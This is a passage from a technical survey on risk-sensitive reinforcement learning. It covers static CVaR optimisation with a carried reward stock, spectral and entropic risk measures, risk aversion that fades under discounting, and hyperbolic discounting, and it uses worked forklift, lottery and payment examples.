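The best action often depends on the reward the machine has already received. Suppose a forklift first receives 0 or 10 with equal probability, then chooses between a certain 4 and a gamble that yields 0 or 12 with equal probability. At α = 50% and without discounting, always taking the 4 gives a static CVaR of 4, and always gambling gives 5. Gambling only after a first reward of 0 gives 6. No policy that ignores the first reward can exceed 5.

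Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 how to find such policies. They started from the formula for CVaR as an optimized certainty equivalent:

CVaR_α(G) = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[max(η − G, 0)] }

For a fixed target η, the best policy is the one with the smallest expected shortfall below η. The search over policies can therefore come first, and the search over targets second. Writing the initial stock as c₀ = −η turns the first search into maximising E[min(c₀ + G₀, 0)]. After one reward r,

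c₀ + G₀ = c₀ + r + γG₁ = γ((c₀ + r)/γ + G₁)

If the controller updates its stock by the rule

c′ = (c + r)/γ

then the problem at the next step has the same form as the original one. Repeating the argument gives

C₀ + G₀ = γᵗ(C_t + G_t)

The factor γᵗ is positive, so it scales the shortfalls of all actions equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. The controller therefore needs no information about the past beyond the current state and stock. The update depends on exponential discounting, and other discount functions require a different record.

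A negative stock is the amount that the controller still has to earn to meet its target, measured in current terms. In the example, c₀ is −12. After a first reward of 0, the stock is still −12, and the controller gambles because the expected shortfall is 6 with the gamble and 8 with the certain 4. After a first reward of 10, the stock is −2, and the controller takes the certain 4 because the expected shortfall is 0, compared with 1 for the gamble. With γ = 0.9, a stock of −12 would become −13.3 after a reward of 0, because later rewards count for less.

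This behaviour may not be what a safety engineer wants. Once the target is out of reach, the shortfall depends only on the mean return, so the controller no longer accounts for risk. Actions that are certain to meet the target all have a shortfall of 0, even if some earn less reward than others. Both effects follow from static CVaR itself. A machine that must keep avoiding risk after an early loss needs a separate safety limit or a different objective.

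It remains to choose the initial stock, by maximising

−c₀ + (1/α) × (the best achievable E[min(c₀ + G₀, 0)])

At the optimum, −c₀ is an α-quantile of the best policy's return. When the forklift reaches the corner with α = 10%, a target of 4.05 gives a value of 4.05 at low speed, while a target of 9 gives −40.5 at either speed. The right initial stock is therefore −4.05, and the controller drives slowly. The same trained controller can work for every α because α affects only the initial stock.

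### Conditions on the objective

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, extend the method to learners that store whole return distributions for each state and stock. They prove that it works for any objective, applied to the stock plus the return, that meets these conditions:

- **Indifference to mixtures.** If one set of return distributions scores at least as well as another from every starting point, it also does so when the starting point is random.
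- **Indifference to γ.** Multiplying two returns by γ never reverses their ranking.
- **Lipschitz continuity.** The score changes by at most a fixed multiple of the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. Only discounted problems without a time limit need this condition.

CVaR fails the mixture condition. At the blocked dock, a guaranteed 5 has a higher CVaR than another attempt, but mixing in the runs where the first dock is free reverses the ranking. The stock method avoids this problem by optimising the expected shortfall, which meets all three conditions, and then choosing the initial stock.

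The table applies the conditions to objectives of the form E[f(c + G)].

| f(x) | Discounted, no time limit | Discounted, fixed time limit | Undiscounted, fixed time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, min(x, 0) or −\|x\| | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| −x² | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | Can fail | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| 1 if x is above a fixed positive margin, otherwise 0 | Can fail | Can fail | Guaranteed |

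The third row is the probability of beating a target, which is a natural way to write a safety requirement. Ávila Pires and colleagues show how this objective can fail. Suppose a controller can either collect a reward of 1 and finish, or wait and receive nothing for that step, and its objective is the probability that the return is positive. Waiting one more step doesn't lower this probability as long as the controller collects the reward eventually. Waiting and collecting therefore tie at every step, and a controller that always breaks the tie in favour of waiting never collects the reward. Expected shortfall avoids this problem because the discounted reward shrinks with every delay.

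Without either of the first two conditions, acting greedily fails in some problems even if the learner knows the optimal return distributions exactly. Whether Lipschitz continuity is necessary is an open question.

### The stock in practice

Ávila Pires and colleagues built DηN, which is QR-DQN with the stock as an extra input. They first tested it on four-by-four grids at γ = 0.997. In a grid without randomness, they set eight target returns between −8 and 7, and the average error was at most 0.15.

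In the CVaR test, one corner of the grid gave a guaranteed reward of 1. Another gave a reward of 3 but was surrounded by cells that gave a penalty of 2 half of the time. The second corner had the higher mean return. The trained controller went to the safe corner at low α and chose the risky one more often as α rose. The same network was used for all risk levels, and only the initial stock changed.

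Some episodes ended with a return of 0, a poor result at any level. Estimation errors had made every action look certain to meet the target, so all the scores were 0 and the controller chose moves at random. Meanwhile, dividing by γ made the negative stock larger at each step, until no future return could offset it. At γ = 0.997 the stock grows by only 0.3% per step, or about 5% over a 16-step episode, but at γ = 0.99 it grows 2.7-fold in 100 steps. With exact estimates, a controller whose target is out of reach would maximise its mean return, so the failures came from the estimation errors and the random tie-breaking. Breaking ties by mean return would be a sensible safeguard.

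Heavy weights on a shortfall also magnify estimation errors. In another grid, the controller had to finish quickly without letting its return fall below a set level. With that level at 0, raising the weight on the shortfall from 50 to 500 lengthened the average episode from 5.9 steps to 12.1, although it should hardly have changed the best behaviour. The best possible length was 5 steps.

The last test used the game Pong, where the controller had to reach a requested discounted score. At 15 decisions per second, γ = 0.997 gives a time constant of 22 seconds. A point scored after 25 seconds changes the return by only 0.32, and one scored after a minute by 0.07, so Ávila Pires and colleagues shortened the games from thirty minutes to 25 seconds. For requested scores between −4 and 2, the controller missed by less than 0.3 on average, but when they requested 4, it averaged only 2.26.

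Training on Pong worked only after the stocks in the recorded data were edited. The stock does not affect how the game responds to an action, so the learner can reuse a recorded transition with any other stock. This gives it experience of being far ahead of or behind its target without playing those games. The edit would be invalid if the stock affected the machine, for example if a controller that had fallen behind received extra power.

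### Spectral risk measures

A pure CVaR learner ignores differences between returns above its target, which wastes information about what success looks like. A spectral risk measure such as half the mean plus half the 10% CVaR avoids this. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, optimise static spectral measures with quantile networks. The controller keeps a record of two numbers, the discounted reward so far, S, and the current discount weight, C = γᵗ. It takes the action that maximises E[h(S + C × G)], where G is the return from now on. For the half-and-half measure,

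h(x) = ½x + ½(q + 10 min(x − q, 0))

where q is the 10% quantile of the return from the start of the run. Training alternates between finding the best policy for the current h and recalculating q from that policy's returns.

Moghimi and Ku prove that the score never falls from one round to the next, but it can still settle below the best possible score. Suppose the forklift earns 0.44 per step at low speed instead of 0.45, which lowers its return to 3.96. If training starts from full speed, q is 9, and h gives full speed −18.2 and low speed −18.7. The controller therefore stays at full speed permanently, although the true score of low speed is 3.96. If training starts from low speed, the controller stays there. A team using this method should start from several policies, including a very cautious one, and keep the best result. For CVaR alone, searching over all initial stocks avoids the problem,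 but a general spectral measure has too many quantiles for this search to be practical.

The learned distributions also show the risk level a static plan implies later in the run. For CVaR at level α, the implied level is the probability, given what has happened so far, that the final return will be in the worst fraction α of the original distribution. (If many runs land exactly on the quantile, only a share of them counts.) In the two-dock example, the level rises from 20% at the start to about 38% at the blocked dock. At 38%, a second attempt has a CVaR of 22, which is higher than the certain 5. An auditor can use this calculation to explain why a controller seems to take more risk partway through a run.

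In a simulated trading task, Moghimi and Ku's method had a 50% CVaR of 0.27 when trained for that level, compared with 0.14 for the step-by-step rule. At the 20% level, the step-by-step rule did slightly better, with −0.17 against −0.21. In a simulated moon landing with wind, training for half the mean plus half the 20% CVaR gave a 20% CVaR of −2.9, while training for the 20% CVaR alone gave −13.5. This is only weak evidence for giving the mean some weight, because the standard deviations between training runs were 21 and 15.

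### Carrying the risk level instead

A risk level is easier to put on a grid than a stock, because it always lies between 0 and 1 while a stock can be any real number. In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed a method that tracks the risk level throughout the run, and many later algorithms built on it. The method interprets CVaR pessimistically, imagining an adversary that can make any outcome up to 1/α times as likely. The adversary acts at each step. If it doubles the probability of a next state, the risk level in that state also doubles. The controller chooses its action from the state and the current risk level.

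Hau and colleagues found in 2023 that this method can return the wrong policy. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) explain why by proving that the method never underestimates a policy's true static CVaR but can overestimate it, which can make the policy look safer than it is.

Suppose a forklift enters one of two aisles with equal probability, and α is 50%. In the first aisle, it can wait, for a return of 0, or squeeze past an obstacle, for a return of −10 or 30 with equal probability. The second aisle always gives a return of 5. Waiting gives a static CVaR of 0 and squeezing past gives −2.5, so the best possible value is 0, but the risk-level method gives 1.67.

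The error arises because the adversary's weights change the forklift's action in the calculation, whereas the real forklift's action does not depend on them. To reach the true value, the adversary would have to put all its weight on the first aisle, which would raise the risk level there to 1. At that level the policy squeezes past, for a mean of 10, so the adversary stops at a weight of 2/3, where both actions in the first aisle are worth 0. The remaining third goes to the second aisle, which adds 5/3.

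The method gives the correct CVaR for a policy that does not depend on the risk level. Moghimi and Ku use the same decomposition safely because they apply it to explain a finished policy rather than to find one.

Godbout and Durand also prove that a single deterministic policy based on the state and risk level cannot always be best for every starting risk level, whatever algorithm is used to train it. In one problem, starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all lead to the same state with a risk level of 50%, but each requires a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level. A stock-based policy avoids this conflict because different risk levels can start from different stocks.

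### A reward at every step

Bäuerle and Ott's original method bases the learner's reward entirely on the final shortfall, so the learner has little to guide it during a long run. In a discounted problem without a time limit, each update multiplies the predicted value of the next state by γ and adds nothing. If the predictions are bounded, as they are in most software, they converge to 0 for every state and stock, so they can't be used to choose between actions.

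Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, solve this by rewarding the controller at each step for reducing its shortfall:

new reward = max(−c, 0) − max(−(c + r), 0)

With a stock of −10, earning 1 reduces the shortfall from 10 to 9, so the new reward is 1. With a stock of 2, the new reward is 0 for any gain and −3 for a loss of 5. The stock update makes c + r equal to γc′, so the second term at each step cancels the discounted first term at the next. The new rewards over a whole run therefore sum to the initial shortfall minus the final one. The initial shortfall is the same for every policy, so the best policy does not change.

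Each update now shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ from any bounded starting guess. Muni and colleagues also prove that a designer can limit the stock to the range ±r_max/(1−γ), where r_max is the largest absolute reward, without changing the best value. For rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the range is −100 to 100. This limit keeps the stock from growing without bound and allows a finite grid, and they bound the grid's error in terms of its spacing. Their grid analysis assumes that no reward is positive, though they note that the results can be adapted.

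The formula for the new reward also follows from a theorem in the paper by Ávila Pires and colleagues that turns suitable objectives into ordinary rewards. Both papers write x₋ for the negative part of x, but with opposite signs, so anyone combining their code should check which convention each part uses.

### Adjusting the policy directly

The methods described so far score actions and take the best one. A policy gradient method instead changes the policy's parameters in the direction that most improves the objective. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Yu, Xiao and Ying, 2024) does this for the static CVaR of total cost. In each round, the algorithm first learns the current policy's cost distribution on a fixed grid like C51's. It then calculates how a small change in each parameter would shift probability between costs. It weights each cost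 above the CVaR quantile by its distance from that quantile, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the CVaR.

Yu and colleagues prove that the parameters approach a stationary point, where small changes to them bring no first-order improvement, though a much better policy may exist elsewhere. In a grid world with a cliff, their method found the best policy with far fewer iterations and samples than an earlier method that estimated the gradient from sampled runs.

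The search covers only policies that depend on the current state. In the example with a first reward of 0 or 10, it could reach a CVaR of 5 but not 6. A designer can remove this restriction by adding a stock to the state, but this makes the problem larger.

### Matching the method to the objective

| Method | Extra record it carries | Objective it optimises | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean at each step | None | Mean return | Ignores risk |
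| Highest CVaR at each step | None | Neither static nor dynamic CVaR in general | The attitude to risk depends on when a choice arises |
| Nested CVaR with dynamic programming (Osogami) | None | Dynamic CVaR | Hard to interpret; overreacts to ordinary noise |
| Moving target (Lim and Malik) | Target | Static CVaR, if the best policy ignores past rewards | No proof that learning converges |
| Distributional dynamic programming (Ávila Pires and colleagues) | Stock | Static CVaR and other objectives that meet the conditions | Needs accurate distributions over a wide range of stocks |
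| Alternating updates (Moghimi and Ku) | Past reward and discount weight | Static spectral risk measures | May settle on a poor policy |
| Risk-level method (Chow and colleagues) | Risk level | Intended for static CVaR | Can overstate the CVaR and choose the wrong policy |
| Redistributed reward (Muni and colleagues) | Stock | Static CVaR | Error from the grid |
| Distributional policy gradient (Yu and colleagues) | None | Static CVaR among policies that use only the current state | May stop at a local optimum |

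## Allowing for risk aversion that fades with time

Static entropic risk does not need the stock that static CVaR requires. If a machine has earned a discounted reward S by step t, and its return from then on is G, then

exp(−β(S + γᵗG)) = exp(−βS) × exp(−βγᵗG)

The factor exp(−βS) is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. The best action depends only on the current state and on βγᵗ, the risk coefficient that applies to G. This coefficient shrinks at every step. With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, it is 0.37 after 100 steps and about 0.05 after 300, so a controller that starts out strongly risk-averse ends up close to risk-neutral.

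### Why caution fades

Discounting compresses late returns into a narrow range, where exponential utility is almost linear and so only the mean matters. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give the general rule that applying the risk measure to a return scaled by δ, then dividing by δ, gives a value that approaches the return's mean as δ approaches 0. They state the rule for every optimized certainty equivalent, but it needs a utility function that is smooth at zero. CVaR's utility has a kink there, so scaling a return by δ also scales its CVaR by δ, and dividing by δ gives back the original CVaR.

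Suppose the forklift from the first section earns 0.40 per step at low speed instead of 0.45. Low speed then has a guaranteed return of 3.6, while full speed still averages 4.05 with a 5% chance of tipping the load. At γ = 0.9, low speed is better only if the coefficient is above about 0.0018. A controller that starts with β = 0.05 therefore picks low speed if it decides at step 31 or earlier and full speed if it decides later, even though the corner, the load and the chance of tipping are the same.

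The Bellman equation for this objective has to carry the coefficient along with the state. If W(s, β) is the best achievable entropic risk of the return from state s, then

W(s, β) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (1/β) log E[exp(−βγ W(s′, βγ))] }

Finding W at one state for the coefficient β requires W at the next state for βγ, which requires W at the state after that for βγ², and so on. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, handle this by iterating twice, once from the lowest possible value and once from the highest. After n rounds, the two results differ by at most 2γⁿ/(1−γ) times the largest absolute reward. If γ = 0.99 and the largest absolute reward is 1, the difference is less than 0.01 after 1,000 rounds.

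### A preference that reverses

An agent that doesn't reduce its risk coefficient over time can contradict its own plan. Osogami illustrates this with two ways of paying a bill. X carries a 30% chance of having to pay $1,000 in one year, and Y carries a 10% chance of having to pay $2,000 in two years. The discount factor is 0.92 per year, the risk coefficient is 0.001 per dollar, and the agent learns nothing about either payment during the first year. The table gives the entropic risk of each cost in dollars, so lower is better.

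| When the agent evaluates | Coefficient | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.001 | 373 | 367 | Y |
| Just before the first year ends | 0.001 | 416 | 425 | X |
| Just before the first year ends | 0.00092 | 406 | 399 | Y |

The plan to use Y remains optimal for the agent's original objective. To follow it, the agent must evaluate the later decision with the faded coefficient, 0.001 × 0.92. The figures in the last row are those in the top row divided by 0.92, so the ranking stays the same. An agent that resets the coefficient to 0.001 switches to X, although nothing has changed except that a year has passed. A risk-neutral agent would choose Y on both dates.

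The reversal can be expensive. The agent that goes back to 0.001 would pay up to $9 to switch from Y to X. Its risk under its original objective would then be 382 instead of 367. In this example, the reversal occurs only for coefficients between about 0.00096 and 0.00104. But a machine makes thousands of decisions, and some are likely to be this close.

### A policy that eventually settles

Because the coefficient changes, the best action in a given state may depend on the step number. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner prove that with finitely many states and actions, there is always an optimal policy that stops changing after some fixed step. This holds because, for each discount factor, a single policy is optimal for all sufficiently small coefficients, and the fading coefficient eventually stays in that range. They wrote a new proof because they could not reproduce parts of an older one and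 found an error in it. The result can fail with infinitely many states.

The final policy maximises the mean return. If several policies tie on the mean, it is the one with the lowest variance, and further ties depend on higher moments. The policy is therefore still cautious, but only where caution doesn't lower the mean return. For example, with the original reward of 0.45 per step, the forklift's two speeds have equal mean returns, so it would drive slowly however late it reached the corner.

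The main numerical example is a series of lotteries, one every two steps, each with a prize of 7 that arrives one step after the choice. The player can pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning, play for free with a 50% chance, or accept 1 and play with a 20% chance. With β = 1 and γ = 0.95, the best plan is to accept the 1 in the first four lotteries and pay for the 80% chance in all later ones. This plan has an entropic risk of 22.8, compared with 21.4 for always paying, 15.6 for always accepting the 1 and 15.5 for always playing for free.

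The player switches at step 8, when the coefficient has fallen to 0.66. This is well within the effective horizon of 20 steps, so fading can matter long before discounting has made the rewards negligible. The coefficient at which the player switches hardly depends on γ, but it takes longer to reach when γ is larger. By the same calculation, the player switches at step 40 for γ = 0.99 and around step 390 for γ = 0.999.

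As γ approaches 1, the cautious phase in this example becomes arbitrarily long. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner consider processes in which the starting state soon has little influence, whatever the controller does. For these, once γ is close enough to 1, the decision rule for the first step is also optimal for the undiscounted, long-run average version of entropic risk. The rule the controller eventually settles on can be different. A designer who wants the long-run risk-averse behaviour should therefore use the first-step rule at every step.

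Small changes in γ can also change the optimal policy. With a prize of 3.5, the risk-neutral choice changes at γ ≈ 0.9525. A player with β = 1 accepts the 1 forever at γ = 0.95, but starts paying at step 72 when γ = 0.953 and at step 54 when γ = 0.96. In another of their examples, one policy is optimal at γ = 0.5 for every coefficient up to about 3.5, but at γ = 0.51 the risk-neutral policy is optimal only for coefficients up to about 0.001. A team that changes γ should therefore recompute the policy, even if β stays the same.

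### Planning with a fading coefficient

Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, derived a dynamic programme for this objective by letting the risk level in the value function depend on time. Since the problem becomes almost risk-neutral in the end, a planner can cut the infinite chain of equations short:

1. Choose a step at which to switch to risk-neutral behaviour.
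2. Solve the ordinary risk-neutral problem and use its policy from that step onwards.
3. Work backwards from the switch to step 0, using the coefficient βγᵗ at step t, and store the best action for every state and step.

Moghimi and colleagues generalise the reasoning behind the switch. They prove that if rewards are bounded and the utility function is smooth and strictly increasing, a static objective ranks actions increasingly by their mean return as the run goes on. If D is the total remaining discount weight, an action's effect on the mean is roughly proportional to D, but the correction for the utility's curvature is proportional to D², so the correction becomes negligible by comparison as D shrinks.

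For entropic risk they also bound the loss from switching. The entropic risk of a quantity that varies over a range w is at most βw²/8 below its mean. If the rewards span a range Δ, the rest of the run can change the discounted return by at most ΔD, so the loss is at most

βΔ²D²/8

With γ = 0.99, β = 1, Δ = 1 and a switch at step 500, D is 0.99⁵⁰⁰/0.01 = 0.657, and the loss is at most 0.054.

| Step of the switch | Coefficient | Remaining weight D | Largest possible loss |
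|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 36.6 | 167 |
| 300 | 0.049 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.66 | 0.054 |
| 700 | 0.0009 | 0.088 | 0.001 |

The returns span a range of only 100, so the bound is useless for a switch at step 100 but tight enough for most purposes at step 500. At γ = 0.999, the switch would have to happen no earlier than about step 7,300 for the same guarantee.

Late behaviour can be unsafe even when the loss by this measure is small, because the bound is in units of reward at step 0. In units of reward at step 500, the same loss could be as large as 8.2, and even that figure uses the faded coefficient. The result justifies a shortcut in computing the plan, but it does not show that people near the machine at step 500 should accept a risk-neutral controller.

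The proof does not carry over to a mixture of the mean and CVaR, because it requires that adding a fixed amount to a return raise its certainty equivalent (the sure amount with the same expected utility) by exactly that amount. For example, under the utility for half the mean plus half the 10% CVaR, a return of 1 or −1 with equal probability has a certainty equivalent of −0.45. Adding 1 to both outcomes raises the certainty equivalent to 1, an increase of 1.45.

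### Choosing the coefficient

Hau and colleagues' dynamic programme also handles entropic value at risk (EVaR), which replaces the coefficient with a level α, like that of CVaR:

EVaR_α(G) = max over β > 0 of { entropic risk of G with coefficient β + (log α)/β }

EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same level, so a policy with a good EVaR also has a good CVaR. But the gap can be large. For the forklift at full speed, the 10% CVaR is −40.5 and the 10% EVaR is −78.7. The maximum occurs at β ≈ 0.05, and in a discounted problem that coefficient fades like any other. *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) had earlier used the same two risk measures to combine aversion to random outcomes with aversion to errors in the model.

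The choice is simpler for an undiscounted run of fixed length, where the coefficient β stays constant. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the optimal policy changes at only finitely many values of β. In randomly generated problems, each change almost always affects a single state at a single step. The paper's algorithm finds all the optimal policies, so a designer can compare their CVaRs or failure probabilities directly, without interpreting β.

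### Objectives that do not fade in this way

Recursive entropic risk applies the measure afresh at every step with the same β:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (γ/β) log E[exp(−βV(s′))] }

The only structural change is that γ now multiplies the logarithm instead of appearing inside the exponential, so the coefficient no longer shrinks. Mortensen and Talebi prove that this objective always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so the agent doesn't have to track a clock or a stock. With β = 0.05, the forklift drives slowly at the corner whether it gets there at step 1 or step 10,000. In the payment example, with the measure applied once a year, the agent prefers X at the start, by 382 to 418, and still prefers it a year later.

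Mortensen and Talebi note that a static objective may let a machine enter high-risk states as long as the risk of the whole run is controlled. A recursive objective discourages this at every step, but can be too conservative. For independent normal rewards with a mean and standard deviation of 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.99, static entropic risk subtracts about 25 from the mean return of 100, and the recursive version subtracts about 50. Unlike the penalty from nested CVaR, the recursive entropic penalty does not grow when the controller runs faster on the same continuous disturbance, because it depends on variances, which add up over time. Its main drawback is the exponential sample requirement that Bahrami and colleagues analysed.

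Static CVaR has no coefficient that could fade, but its risk aversion can end more abruptly because it ignores differences between returns above the target. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so the return from any step is at least −100. If a machine is 5 ahead of its target at step 299, in units of reward at step 0, its stock exceeds 100. Every action then scores the same, including one that leads to a failure at every later step. Moghimi and colleagues recommend adding some weight on the mean, but with that change a controller this far ahead is risk-neutral.

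| Objective | Attitude to risk late in a run | What the policy must track |
|---|---|---|
| Static entropic risk, discounted | Close to risk-neutral | State and step number |
| Static entropic risk, fixed length, γ = 1 | Same coefficient throughout | State and time remaining |
| Recursive entropic risk | Same coefficient throughout | State |
| Static CVaR | Indifferent if far ahead of the target, risk-neutral if the target is out of reach | State and stock |

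If γ is a survival probability instead of a weight, the coefficient again stays at β.

### Machines that run for months

The example controller from the procedure for choosing γ has a time constant of 29 seconds, so its risk coefficient falls to 5% of its original value after 87 seconds and to about one part in 30,000 after five minutes. If the machine runs for months and follows its initial plan, it is risk-neutral for practically all of that time. A safety case that cites the value of β would therefore describe the machine's risk aversion for only the first minute or two.

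Many controllers avoid this fading by accident, because their software applies the same β at every step to the predicted return from that step on, which amounts to restarting the objective each time. An auditor can test for fading by presenting the same physical state with the step counter at 0 and at 10,000. If the action changes, the caution is probably fading. Otherwise, the controller may be restarting the objective or using the recursive one, and the auditor can tell which from the training code.

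Restarting keeps the machine cautious but can prevent it from ever carrying out its plan. In the lottery example, a player who restarts before every lottery always intends to start paying for the 80% chance after four more rounds, and never does. The player's entropic risk by the original measure is 15.6, worse than the 21.4 from paying every time, and the mean return is 23.9, compared with 37.4 for the original plan. This is a waste if the prizes are money, but if losing a lottery stands for injuring someone, constant caution may be exactly what the designer wanted, and the original objective is at fault.

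A restart is most useful at a real boundary, such as a new shift, a new load or the arrival of different people, when the machine has no unfinished commitments. It is harmful in the middle of a task that yields a reward only on completion. For example, a controller that restarts halfway through a long repair may abandon it for the same reason that the agent in the payment example switches from Y to X.

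The interval between restarts must also suit the time constant. With T = 29 s, restarting at the beginning of each eight-hour shift restores caution for only a minute or two. Raising T to eight hours would keep the coefficient above 37% of its initial value until the end of the shift, but at 10 Hz the effective horizon would be 288,000 steps, which makes learning very difficult. If a task has a definite end and is short enough to learn, setting γ = 1 keeps the coefficient constant. If a task has no end and every exposure to danger deserves the same caution, the recursive objective is the more natural choice.

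## Replacing the exponential discount

With a constant γ, the weight of a reward and the coefficient of static entropic risk are both multiplied by γ at each step. Raising γ slows this decay, but it also lengthens the horizon from the first step onwards and makes learning harder. A designer can instead change the shape of the discount or drop it.

### What a single γ cannot express

A constant γ gives the right mean return for a machine with a known, constant risk of stopping. Engineers often know that risk only roughly. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus and colleagues build on a 1998 result by Peter Sozou for this case. Suppose each run has its own hazard rate λ, which the controller cannot see, and λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k. The chance of surviving to step t, averaged over all possible hazards, is

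d(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

Using this function as the discount weight is called hyperbolic discounting. Other beliefs about the hazard give other functions. For instance, if λ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and k, the weight is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

The one-step factor is the ratio of each weight to the previous one. It stays at γ under exponential discounting but rises towards 1 under hyperbolic discounting. The table compares exponential discounting at γ = 0.99 with hyperbolic discounting at k = 0.01, which has about the same average hazard.

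| Step | Weight, γ = 0.99 | Weight, k = 0.01 | One-step factor, k = 0.01 | Horizon from this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9901 | 101 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.9950 | 201 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.17 | 0.9983 | 601 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.09 | 0.9991 | 1,101 |

The last column is 1/(1 − one-step factor), which increases by 1 with each time step. The risk coefficient also fades more slowly than under the exponential discount. After 1,000 steps, static entropic risk still applies 9% of the original β, instead of 0.004%.

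Hyperbolic discounting also allows preferences to reverse with delay. In an example from Fedus and colleagues, a stranger offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the $1 million today, but would choose the larger sum if the dates were 365 and 366 days away. A constant daily γ gives the same choice in both cases, because only the one-day gap matters. Hyperbolic discounting produces the reversal for any k above 0.1 per day.

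In some tasks, an outcome matters equally whenever it occurs. An injury at step 10,000 is as bad as one at step 10, and a weight that decreases over time can't express that. The undiscounted objectives later in this section suit such tasks better.

A hyperbolic weight, like a constant γ, reproduces a hazard's effect on the mean return but not on the tail of the return distribution. A designer who wants protection against an uncertain hazard should therefore simulate the hazard, drawing a new rate for each run, instead of relying on the discount.

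### The stationary method and the objection to it

Ordinary learning updates need a constant γ, but a hyperbolic weight is a mixture of exponential ones:

1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) γᵗ dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1)

For a fixed policy, the hyperbolic mean return is therefore the same mixture of ordinary mean returns. Fedus and colleagues train one network to predict the mean return for several discount factors. A weighted sum of these predictions approximates the integral, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum.

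They tested the idea in a simulated choice between paths, where path i has length i² and a reward of i at its end. The hazard was random with k = 0.05. Predictions with the correct k had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for a single γ. The advantage depended on guessing the hazard well. With k at half its true value, the error was 0.814, worse than for the best single γ. When the true hazard came from a uniform distribution, the error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

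The hyperbolic agent beat a strong baseline in 14 of 19 Atari games. However, an agent that learned the same predictions but acted on a single discount factor did about as well. Fedus and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra predictions, which help the network learn useful features, rather than to the hyperbolic choice of actions.

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, object that this method's values and policy do not change with time. A machine that has survived for a long time probably faces a low hazard, and the best policy should use this evidence. If the initial belief about the hazard is exponential with mean k, the expected hazard after t steps is k/(1 + kt), so for k = 0.05 it falls from 5% per step to 0.8% after 100 steps.

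For example, suppose a forklift must choose one last job, either a 10-step job worth 10 or a 60-step job worth 20, and k = 0.05. At step 0, the short job is worth 10/1.5 = 6.7 and the long one 20/4 = 5. At step 100, the weights relative to that step are 6/6.5 and 6/9, so the short job is worth 9.2 and the long one 13.3. The long job becomes the better choice after step 20, but the stationary agent always takes the short job because it evaluates every decision as if it were at step 0. Resetting the step count to 0 makes sense only if the hazard has changed, such as when the forklift moves to a new site.

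Schultheis and colleagues derive a continuous-time equation in which the value depends on both state and time. In a simulated investment task, the resulting policy spent its income at first and switched to investing once the expected hazard had fallen. With exponential discounting, the learned preference between spending and investing did not change with time. Their method needs a known model of the system and a finite set of actions.

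### A stock and an operator that depend on time

Moghimi and colleagues combine general discount functions with risk measures. The discount weight d_t can follow any positive sequence that starts at 1 and never increases. The one-step factor is

d̂_t = d_{t+1}/d_t

and the stock of past rewards follows the rule

c_{t+1} = (c_t + r_{t+1})/d̂_t

When d_t = γᵗ, this is the exponential stock from the section on choosing actions. The total still splits as C₀ + G₀ = d_t(C_t + G_t), so the controller can evaluate a late action by its effect on the return of the whole run.

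The shape of the discount affects how fast the stock grows. If no further rewards arrive, a shortfall grows about 23,000-fold in 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, but only 11-fold with k = 0.01. The slower growth should make the stock easier for a network to handle.

The distributional Bellman operator now differs from step to step. It builds the distribution of R_{t+1} + d̂_t G_{t+1}, where G_{t+1} is the return from the next state, stock and step. If the run has a known length T, backward induction finds the best policy:

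1. Set the return at step T to 0 for every state and stock.
2. Move back one step. For each state, stock and action, build the return distribution from the distributions at the next step.
3. Choose the action that gives the best score for d_t(c + G), which is the whole return in units of reward at step 0.
4. Repeat until step 0.
5. For an optimized certainty equivalent with utility u, choose the initial stock c₀ that maximises −c₀ + E[u(c₀ + G₀)].

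This procedure keeps only one of the conditions that Ávila Pires and colleagues needed, indifference to mixtures. Because step 3 measures everything in units of step 0, multiplying by γ need not preserve the ranking of returns. Entropic risk and the mean-variance objective therefore fit into the framework alongside CVaR.

Moghimi and colleagues also bound the loss from approximation. If each step adds an error ε_t to the distributions, the slope of the utility is at most L, and the grid of initial stocks has spacing δ, the policy falls short of the best score by at most

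2L Σ d_t ε_t + (1 + L)δ/2

For 10% CVaR, L is 10. Over 1,000 steps, the weights add up to 100 under the exponential discount with γ = 0.99 and to 240 under the hyperbolic discount with k = 0.01, so the same error per step can have 2.4 times as large an effect under the hyperbolic discount.

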